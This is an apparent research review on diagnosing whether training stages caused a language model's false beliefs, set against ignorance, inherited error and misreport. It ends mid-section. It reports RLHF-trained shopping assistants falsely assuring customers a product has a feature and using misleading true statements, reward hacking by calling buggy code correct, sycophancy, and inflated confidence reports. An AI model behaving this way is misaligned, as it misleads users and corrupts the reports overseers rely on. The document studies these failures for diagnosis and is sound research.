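# How to tell whether training pressure caused a model's false belief

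## What it means for training to cause a false belief

Training adjusts a large language model's parameters so that its outputs score better on some objective, such as predicting text, imitating example answers or passing an automatic test. None of these objectives is exactly the same as being right. Training pressure is the tendency of an objective to reinforce a statement, or an internal state of the model, whether or not it is true. When a model is confidently wrong, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether training pressure caused the error, because the same answer can arise in several different ways.

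In this work, a model's "belief" is what it treats as true across several measures: its answers, the probabilities it assigns, its internal activations and its actions. The term does not imply conscious belief.

### Four explanations for one error

Suppose a coding assistant fixes bugs and reports after every fix that it is 95% sure the fix works, but only 60% of its fixes work. These figures are invented, though researchers have measured gaps of this kind in real coding agents. A well-calibrated assistant, meaning one whose stated confidence matches its success rate, would report 60%, so something has raised this assistant's stated confidence by 35 points.

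Ignorance is the most mundane candidate explanation. The assistant never learned to tell a working fix from a broken one, or cannot recall what it would need to do so, and the figure it prints carries no information about the fix. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested for ignorance on trivia questions in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They drew six answers from a model and counted it as lacking the knowledge if the right answer never appeared, and as having it if the right answer appeared every time. Models that had the knowledge still answered wrongly in 4% to 24% of cases when the prompt changed. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors that came from missing knowledge.

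An inherited error comes from imitating the training text. Programmers often write "this should fix it" and rarely write "this has a 60% chance of working", and a model that learns to predict their text can pick up the habit even if no reward ever favoured it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are highly likely given the training text. It distinguishes them from failures to learn, such as when GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The paper tested models on 817 questions that targeted misconceptions. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror,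 which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

That result is now out of date. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human baseline on the benchmark's 2025 two-choice version. It also reports that a classifier using six surface features of the answers, chiefly the number of negations, could separate true from false with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions. The scores are therefore less meaningful than they were, but the concept is still in use.

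The remaining two explanations differ in what the model represents. In a misreport, the assistant's internal measures still put the fix at about 60%, but it prints 95%. In an induced belief, training has changed what the model treats as true, so the internal measures have moved as well, and the printed 95% accurately reports the model's belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty, stating something the system assesses to be false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood the system assesses to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no way to find out what a system assesses to be true.

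The four explanations make different predictions about the rest of the evidence:

| Explanation | Same model before assistant training | Internal measures now | Actions now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Cannot tell good fixes from bad | Barely differ between good and bad fixes | Same after good and bad fixes |
| Inherited error | Already overconfident | Close to 95% | Moves on without testing |
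| Misreport | Closer to 60% | Still close to 60% | Runs extra tests, keeps a backup |
| Induced belief | Closer to 60% | Close to 95% | Moves on without testing |

Inherited error and induced belief look identical in the finished model, so telling them apart requires an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Misreport and induced belief can share the same training history and produce the same statements, so telling those apart requires internal measures and evidence from the model's actions. Actions can mislead because training also shapes habits directly. An assistant rewarded for finishing quickly may skip the tests whatever it believes about the fix. The 35 points may also have several sources. The model might have reached 75% from its reading alone, then gained ten points from example answers and another ten from a reward.

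### What each stage of training reinforces

Which pressures could have acted on a model depends on how developers built it, and the order of steps is now fairly standard. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these steps for a family of models released with every checkpoint and dataset. In pretraining, the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. A third phase extends the length of text the model can handle and produces the base model.

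Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. Preference training then moves it towards answers that people or a judge prefer, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Olmo 3 uses DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers, a program checks them, and the result sets the reward. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) follows the same order and releases a checkpoint for each major stage.

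A "before" checkpoint may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. If a base model trained this way is overconfident, the overconfidence need not come from ordinary web pages.

For the coding assistant, text prediction reinforces whatever programmers tend to write next. SFT reinforces the tone of the demonstrations, including the confidence of a demonstrator who had run the tests, even when the model has not. For preference training, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward reflects this preference. RLVR uses a program to check answers, but the check can miss errors. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty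 Is a Race*, describe a reward for judging whether a program is correct. A test can confirm the verdict "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm "correct", so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

If the reward instead counts only fixes that pass, it puts no direct pressure on the model's stated confidence. A rise in that confidence during that stage would then need another explanation, such as a side effect of learning to sound like the answers that pass.

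### The counterfactual definition

A training pressure caused a false belief if the same model, trained without that objective, would not hold it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, put a version of this into symbols. Write θ for the parameters of the finished model and θ′ for the parameters the same run would have produced with one stage's updates skipped. Let γ(x, θ) be some measure of the model's behaviour on input x. The effect of the stage is

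τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′).

If γ is the assistant's confidence in a fix, and that confidence is 95% with the training stage and 60% without it, the stage's effect is 35 percentage points. To measure the cause of a belief, γ has to draw on internal measures and the assistant's actions as well as the figure it prints, because with the printed figure alone, the formula measures the cause of a statement.

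Skipping preference training to get a model "without that objective" removes the reward, but also the prompts, the answer format and many parameter updates, so the comparison can only attribute an effect to the whole stage. An objective ablation changes one part of the objective and keeps the rest of the run fixed, so it can attribute the effect to the reward. Both comparisons need a suitable second model, which is why *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, runs its main tests on open models. Companies that offer a model only through their own interface provide no base version, so an outsider cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models.

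Philosophers have known for decades that counterfactual definitions of causation have difficulty with preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another cause would otherwise have produced. David Lewis proposed the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973 and later revised it heavily in response to doubts about preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

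Training can have this structure. Suppose the example answers in SFT and the preference reward are each enough to bring the assistant to 95%. If we remove either one, the assistant stays at 95%, so by the simple test neither caused anything. It returns to 60% only if we remove both. Suppose instead that SFT teaches the assistant to give a figure, preference training pushes figures up, and each does nothing without the other. Removing either one then eliminates the whole 35-point increase, so each gets an effect of 35 points and the two effects sum to 70.

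There is reason to expect some interaction of this sort, because Ettinger and colleagues chose their preference data partly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The safe remedy is to train all four combinations, but that takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that avoids retraining by adding up the estimated effects of single training steps. It takes much less compute, but it makes the joint effect of two stages equal to the sum of their separate effects, and that sum is wrong in both of these examples.

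Two runs of one recipe can produce models that behave differently even if only the random seed changes, which affects the order of the training data and the initial values of some parameters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, repeated fine-tuning with three seeds to measure this variation, and notes that such repeats are rare because of their cost. With several seeds, the definition becomes the average rate at which the recipe yields the belief with the objective, minus the average rate without it. This describes the recipe, but a developer investigating one released model wants to know about one run, which is the question Zhang and colleagues pose, and the recipe's average may not answer it. Comparing a single pair of runs doesn't help much either if they differ by four points and changing the seed alone can move the figure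 by five.

The definition also has to say which training it means, because text prediction is training too. Lin and colleagues defined imitative falsehoods as errors that the training objective itself encourages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) go further in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showing that text prediction would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They treat a language model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones by the probability it gives them. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections that are small when the model is well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. No classifier can work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least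 20% of birthdays wrong.

Relative to text prediction, an error inherited from the training text is also an induced belief, and some training pressure leads the model to guess even when it doesn't know the answer. Because training causes nearly everything a model does, a diagnosis becomes informative when it specifies both the pressure responsible and the alternative used for comparison, for instance "the preference reward, compared with the same preference training under a reward that ignores tone".

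### What moved, and what moved it

There are two separate questions: whether the belief changed or only the statement, and whether the reward, the data or the answer format caused the change. Evidence on one can leave the other unanswered. If the coding assistant reports 95% after post-training and the base model reported nothing of the kind, the belief may have shifted, or the assistant may only have learned to write percentages.

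*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) mostly examines what post-training changes in a model. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on a judgment with a known answer, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and post-training made them less sensitive to the difference on average. The second task was to judge whether negated statements were true. Probes distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the models turned representations into answers, although it also changed some representations.

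A before-and-after comparison of that kind cannot show which part of the training was responsible, so Laubrock added a training experiment. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. The added data therefore caused the changes, and correct labels in one setting produced false answers in another, even though nothing in the training rewarded falsehood.

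Psychologists face the same inference problem when they ask whether partisans dismiss a study because they dislike its conclusion. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the two standard experiments often cannot show that political motives biased people's reasoning. One experiment describes identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome result, and the other attributes identical information to a friendly or an opposing source. Each change alters the motive, but it also alters other things that affect reasoning. Prior belief is an obvious candidate, and the notes to a podcast interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, raise it as the rival explanation, because someone who already had grounds to doubt the conclusion would also doubt the study, even without a motive.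 Experimenters can sometimes restore a language model to an earlier state and rerun its training from there, which they cannot do with a person's past.

### Why honesty training makes the question urgent

Developers have begun to train for honesty directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) surveys several methods, including OpenAI's "confessions", in which a model writes a separate admission after its main answer and earns a reward for honesty regardless of how well it did the task. Rewarding a model for saying what it believes favors a match between its statements and its beliefs, and training can produce that match by changing either one.

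*Truthful AI* (2021), an early account of the problem, calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. Suppose users reward the coding assistant for sounding sure, and a second reward favours honesty. If the assistant believes a claim is 60% likely to be true and reports 60%, it gets only the honesty reward. If it believes 60% but reports 95%, it gets only the users' approval. If it believes 95% and reports 95%, it gets both. *Truthful AI* argues that training could create this incentive for overconfident beliefs without anyone intending it.

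A test for lying would not catch a false belief caused by training. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) describes the usual test, which asks a question in a neutral setting, takes the answer as the model's belief, then asks again under pressure and looks for a contradiction. An assistant that has come to believe the figure is 95% gives that answer both times and passes, as a calibrated assistant would with 60%. Inspecting the model's internal beliefs for signs of lying has the same weakness, because those beliefs match what it says. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) draws an analogy to the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of human self-deception, in which people conceal things better when they do not know they are concealing them.

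One experiment suggests that the effect of honesty training depends on what the model believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned to admit their mistakes, using questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. The honesty mostly failed to carry over to new situations when the training admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's belief, and much of it carried over when they matched the belief but contradicted the facts. This is encouraging if the aim is sincerity, but it also means that a model with a false belief will sincerely report something false.

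There are reasons to doubt that honesty rewards easily corrupt beliefs in practice, and nothing above shows that they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the view that standard supervised fine-tuning changes a model's behavior but not its beliefs. Models also act on their beliefs, so false ones can lose reward. An assistant that actually believes its fixes are 95% reliable, when they aren't, will skip tests it needed and lose reward wherever a later check catches the failure. The risk should be greatest for beliefs that nothing else depends on, such as a confidence figure that nobody scores against the outcome.

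Some designs try to stop the honesty reward from changing what the model believes. *Split Personality Training* puts its honest persona in a small set of added weights and switches them off while the main model answers, so training the persona cannot change the main model. But this cannot correct a false belief the main model already holds.

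## Does the model still hold the right answer?

In a 2024 study of trivia errors, Simhi and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly named the polar bear when asked for the national animal of Greenland. With an added instruction to be truthful and accurate, it named the Arctic fox instead. Ignorance can't explain the wrong answer, because the same model gave the right one under a different prompt.

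If a model never knew the right answer, it can't be misreporting it, and training can't have displaced it. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the model ever knew the answer.

### Testing for ignorance

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, added a check for confidence to the 2024 study's test of whether a model has the answer. The extended test has four steps:

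1. Show the model three solved examples and then a trivia question. Record its most likely answer and five more answers sampled with some randomness. Keep the question only if all six match the reference answer.
2. Ask the question again in a slightly different context. One version opens with a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need a pass mark, and contains a few deliberate typos.
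3. If the model's most likely answer is now wrong, count it as an error despite knowledge.
4. Measure how certain the model was of the wrong answer, and compare the result with a threshold.

The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is a measure of how widely many sampled answers spread once they are grouped by meaning. They set the threshold for each measure at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

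Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge were above the threshold. In Mistral-7B, another small open model, about a fifth of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version with assistant training, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9, so that training may have made the model more confident when wrong.

The confident errors do not seem to be just the few that would turn up by chance in any large set. If they were, the child prompt and the Alice-and-Bob prompt should produce different ones. For Llama on the TriviaQA question set, the confident errors from the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. The researchers had also discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors in advance, in case they were correct answers worded unexpectedly.

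Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, checked whether the knowledge test measures what it should. In six attempts at each TriviaQA question, three small models were right every time on about two thirds of the questions and never right on about 30%, with few in between. On Natural Questions, a harder set, those shares were about a third and more than 60%. The researchers then tried to correct the errors by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to move them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. The vector contains no trivia, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had been labelled as knowing, and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but steering left most of both kinds uncorrected, so it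 can't confirm the label on any single question.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model that answers a question wrongly six times may still know the right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge that three models expressed in their outputs with the knowledge that a scoring method could extract from their internal activations. The scoring method found about 40% more on average. In some cases it ranked the correct answer first even though the model almost never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. With only six attempts, we would conclude that the model didn't know those answers.

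Rewording a question can show that a model still holds the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question in 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They counted the answer as accessible if any combination produced it. The labels mostly settled after about ten wordings. Extra wordings can only move a question from "inaccessible" to "accessible", so the measured number of inaccessible answers is an upper bound on the true number.

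But this rule is too lenient. For the median question it counted as accessible, 17% of wordings produced the right answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model. The rule would also be useless for yes-or-no questions, since a model guessing at random would be right at least once in ten tries more than 99.9% of the time. The six-out-of-six rule is too strict, because it misses knowledge that the model retrieves only sometimes.

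Larger models rarely lack common facts altogether. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts it tested. But the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. A wrong answer from a frontier model is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from its parameters, though failing to recall a fact is still a form of ignorance.

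If training has changed what a model treats as true, the model should give the same wrong answer all six times, and the test will classify that as missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* excludes these cases on purpose, because Simhi and colleagues wanted errors in which the model does not treat the wrong answer as true. Passing the test is therefore evidence against both ignorance and an induced belief, but a failure could come from ignorance, inherited error or induced belief.

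Testing an earlier checkpoint can narrow down the possible explanations. If a model answered correctly six times out of six before a training stage and zero times out of six afterwards, it had already learned the answer, and training either replaced that answer or made it harder to recall.

### Three ways to measure belief

When researchers suspect a misreport, they can't rely on the model's answers to users to show what it treats as true. Instead, they mostly use multiple-choice probabilities, linear probes and consistency across contexts.

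Researchers can ask the model a separate multiple-choice question, such as "Does this fix work? 1) Yes 2) No", and measure the probability it assigns to "1". This gives a graded answer and leaves little room for tone or flattery. But the answer is still an output of the trained model, so training may have changed it too. A model that doesn't know whether the fix works must still divide its probability between "yes" and "no", so 0.7 could mean moderate confidence in the fix or a habit of choosing the first option. Models can also represent information without using it in their answers, as several of Laubrock's base models did with negated statements.

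A linear probe uses the model's activations instead of its answers. In a common version, researchers record the activations on statements they know to be true or false, average each group, and take the difference between the averages as a "truth direction". They then classify a new statement by where its activations fall along that direction.

In most training examples, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so it is hard to know which one a probe has learned to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only where the model complies with its instructions can't tell truth from the prescribed answer. Such a probe can fail on new cases even though the truth is still readable from the activations, and further testing on similar data won't reveal the problem. Researchers need test cases in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ. *The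 Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that probes track the instructed output when a prompt tells the model to deceive. It proposes that models have many truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain.

Probes may also pick up how plausible a statement sounds, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own probes. A popular misconception could then score as "true" because it sounds familiar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalized much less well once judging a statement took a few extra steps. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" may therefore be unreliable for "this patch fixes the bug", which takes more work to assess.

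When a model has had further training, researchers can keep the old probe or fit a new one. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 finding by Nabi that reinforcement learning preserved the accuracy of refitted probes but rotated their direction. Researchers who kept the old probe could then conclude that a belief had changed when only its encoding had. A new probe avoids that problem, but researchers fit it to the correct labels, so it may find information that the model has but never uses.

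The third measure is consistency. A model that believes something should express that belief across different wordings and roles, and in answers to questions about its consequences. But inconsistency doesn't imply dishonesty. The trivia models above changed their answers when the question came from a child, although nothing in that prompt favored the wrong answer. A model can also be consistent without believing what it says, since a reward that applied in every context could produce the same misreport in all of them.

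The measures fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone. But they can disagree in models trained on falsehoods.

### A shopping assistant after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice probabilities to study how RLHF affects a model's regard for the truth. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

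The main experiment used a shopping assistant. Its prompt listed the features of three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the prompt listed that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, and kept everything else the same. This gave 3,600 scenarios. A second language model classified the assistant's statement about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The researchers ran the test on two Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

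In one example, a customer wants a microwave oven with a quick-start button, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the cheapest oven has one. Before RLHF the assistant pointed this out. After RLHF it told the customer that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model claimed that the product had the feature:

| Feature in the assistant's prompt | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after RLHF | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after RLHF |
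|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct answer in its prompt and contradicted it in about two thirds of cases. Across all three conditions, the association between the facts and Llama-3-8b's claims, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The training did achieve its aim, since more than 80% of responses now received the top satisfaction rating.

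Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language in the shopping conversations. Paltering (misleading someone with true statements) rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. On two other sets of prompts, the increases were only about 4% to 10%. These counts are less reliable than the results on product claims because people barely agreed on what qualified, although the AI judge matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases.

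Paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, led customers to make worse decisions. An answer that contained it lowered the measured benefit of the customer's decision by 0.49 on the study's scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards. Paltering also poses a problem for belief measures, because a literally true statement doesn't contradict anything the model believes.

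### The Bullshit Index

To compare claims with beliefs, the researchers asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about the feature. They took the probability of "yes" as its belief, p, and coded its claim, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, μ₀ is its average belief in the statements it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, q is the share of statements it claimed were true, and r is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. A model that systematically lied would also have an index near 0, but with a negative r, because it would claim the opposite of what it believed.

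Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims yes, yes, no and no. Then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If the model changes its last claim to yes, μ₁ falls to 0.6, μ₀ rises to 0.2 and q rises to 0.75. Then r is about 0.49, so one unsupported claim out of four has raised the index to about 0.51, halfway up its scale.

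The index is undefined if the model always claims yes, because there are no "no" claims from which to calculate μ₀. This is awkward because the training pushed the model toward claiming yes. Averaged over the three conditions in the table, Llama-3-8b made positive claims in about 83% of scenarios after RLHF. The closer a model gets to always claiming yes, the more the index depends on its few remaining "no" claims.

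After RLHF the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). That is a large change, but it doesn't distinguish a misreport from an induced belief, so we have to look at the beliefs themselves. Suppose training had raised the four beliefs above to 0.95, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.87. The correlation depends only on their relative spacing, which is the same as before, so the claims yes, yes, no and yes would still give an index of 0.51. But the last "yes" would now be sincere, because the model would believe the statement at 0.87.

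The paper also reports indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, on a different set of prompts. A cautious reader might not read much into these figures. The analysis included only prompts that stated a drawback of the product, so a well-informed model should believe nearly all the statements, which leaves little variation in belief for testing whether its claims follow its beliefs. The correlations printed beside the two figures, −0.48 and −0.13, don't fit the index's formula. They would fit if each were ten times smaller, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

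### Informed but uncommitted?

Liang and colleagues describe what this report calls a misreport. They conclude that RLHF weakened the model's tendency to report the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. Their main evidence is that the model made positive claims much more often after training, even when its measured belief was low.

The belief measure is itself an output of the trained model, so RLHF could have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions as well as how it talks to customers. This is less of a concern when the answers are still accurate. If the model can pick out which products lack a feature, that information must have survived training in a form its outputs can use. If its multiple-choice answers had drifted towards "yes", we couldn't have told whether its belief had changed or only its habit of answering.

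So the evidence favors a misreport when the feature is absent. It is much weaker when the feature is unspecified, which is where false assurance rose the most. In that case the model should be uncertain, but the belief question offers only "yes" and "no", although the question used to classify claims includes an "uncertain" option. A model that knew the feature was unspecified could only express this through an intermediate probability, and a model that was guessing might give the same probability.

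Also, the model in this experiment was "informed" only in the sense that each prompt contained the product facts, so the belief question tested whether it could read them. RLHF might still change beliefs that a model has to draw from its own parameters, such as a coding assistant's view of how often its fixes work.

The experiment also doesn't settle which output should count as the model's belief. The model may treat the feature as absent when it answers a quiz question and as present when it writes a sales reply. Measuring the model's internal state while it writes the reply would be better evidence than asking it a separate question.

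Studies of other models make the "informed but uncommitted" reading more plausible. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used preference training to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. Probes for sycophancy still detected lying about as well as before, and vice versa. The changes were less than 0.026, below the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set for a difference that mattered. A control group with unrelated preference training changed even less.

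That result shows that training changed how a model used an internal signal but left the signal largely in place. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe likewise still detected the truth after a model had learned to bluff. Neither result shows what the shopping assistant represented when it recommended the microwave.

### A preserved truth direction

If truth directions generally survive post-training, researchers could fit a probe on a base model and use it to check the finished assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing base models from the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families with versions that had received only SFT and with fully post-trained versions.

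One study fitted truth directions on simple statements, such as which country a city is in, using five datasets at a time and testing on a sixth. On the fully post-trained Llama model, a probe from the base model was about as accurate as the model's own probe, ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

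Post-training preserved the truth direction better than the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which changed substantially. Removing the post-trained Llama model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the same model reduced them only to 95%. The truth result therefore can't be explained simply by post-training leaving all internal directions unchanged.

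Post-training may change a model's beliefs even if the truth direction stays the same. The probe scores a statement s as σ(h(s) · t), where h(s) is the model's activation on the statement, t is the truth direction, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the same t works before and after training, we can compare the scores from each. They may still differ, because training can alter h(s) enough to move a statement from the "false" side to the "true" side.

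Du and colleagues' own figures include a case where the readings changed. On the statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81.1% accurate on the base model and 95.9% accurate on the fully post-trained one. Because the probe was the same, its classification must have changed for at least 14.8% of the statements. These changes were mostly improvements, and they may partly reflect the post-trained model's better handling of the task format. But a stable truth direction doesn't guarantee that changes will be improvements.

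Average accuracy is also weak evidence about any particular belief. A false belief caused by training would add only one error among hundreds of statements, and the researchers chose simple, unambiguous facts that no plausible reward would push a model to deny. A test for such beliefs has to include the statements that the reward favored.

The researchers also looked at where models store knowledge by replacing activations from a false statement with those from a true one, one position at a time, to see which replacements changed the answer. The important positions were nearly identical before and after post-training. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training added new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones.

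The findings don't explain overconfidence. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident a model is without changing which answer it prefers. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they couldn't explain why the models' confidence differed.

### Pressure from the prompt

A wrong answer may also come from something in the prompt rather than a change in the model. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this by asking three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a hidden-looking label that marked one option as correct. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

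The researchers compared the model's answers with and without a hint. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept a different answer, and "aligned" if it chose the hinted option both times. Models rarely switched to an option that the hint hadn't suggested, so the switches were not just general instability. Attributing an earlier answer to the model was the most effective hint. Hints also changed answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra.

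The researchers then removed cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained probes more flexible than linear ones to predict which responses were motivated. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with a score of 65% to 82%, where 50% is chance. After the reasoning, they separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text. In one Qwen model, a related probe identified the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, did little better than chance in the middle, and recovered to 95% near the end.

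A "motivated" answer can still be correct, because the researchers planted hints for every option, including the correct one. The probes detect the hint's influence, not whether the model believes its answer.

More importantly, this experiment changes the prompt and keeps the parameters fixed. Using the notation from the counterfactual definition, the effect of a hint is

γ(x with hint, θ) − γ(x without hint, θ),

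whereas the effect of a training stage is γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′). The first compares two prompts for one model, and the second compares two models on one prompt. A large hint effect shows that the finished model gives way to hints. It doesn't show that training made it do so, since the base model might have given way just as easily.

To find out whether training increased the effect of hints, researchers would have to measure that effect before and after training. Suppose a hint raises the rate of wrong answers by 10 percentage points before a training stage and by 40 after it, while the rate without a hint stays the same. Training has then added 30 points to the hint's effect without making the model less accurate when there is no hint. That would suggest sycophancy, and it would be weak evidence that training had changed the model's beliefs about the questions.

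The hint experiment alone would miss a belief induced by training. If training had already convinced the model that option B was correct, it would choose B with or without a hint for B, and the researchers would label the response "aligned". The answer without a hint is a useful baseline for measuring pressure from the prompt, but it includes any effect of training.

The shopping experiment has the opposite design, using the same prompts before and after RLHF. Its prompts still matter, since each cast the model as a retailer's chatbot. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues prompted existing models to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any further training. RLHF may therefore have taught the shopping assistant to reassure people in general, or only when it is in a sales role.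 Testing the model from before and after RLHF, with and without the sales role, would help show which.

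## Comparing a model before and after each stage of training

Applying the counterfactual definition requires knowing what a model would believe if its training had left out one objective. Researchers can partly determine this when a developer releases a whole lineage, the series of checkpoints that descend from one base model. They ask every checkpoint the same questions and look for the earliest checkpoint that makes the error. The error didn't come from post-training if the base model already makes it, and it probably came from something in SFT if it first appears after that stage.

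Write θ₀ for the base model, θ₁ for the checkpoint after SFT, and so on. The method credits stage k with an effect of

τₖ = γ(x, θₖ) − γ(x, θₖ₋₁).

These effects always add up to the total change from the base model to the finished one, but the split favours whichever cause came first. If the example answers and the preference reward are each enough to bring the coding assistant to 95%, SFT gets all 35 points because it comes first, and preference training gets none. A developer who then fixed only the SFT data would still end up with an assistant that reports 95%.

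### More confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with the assistants developers had made from them. They asked 22,267 factual questions, of which 12,509 came from PopQA, a set with many obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their counts of confident right and wrong answers.

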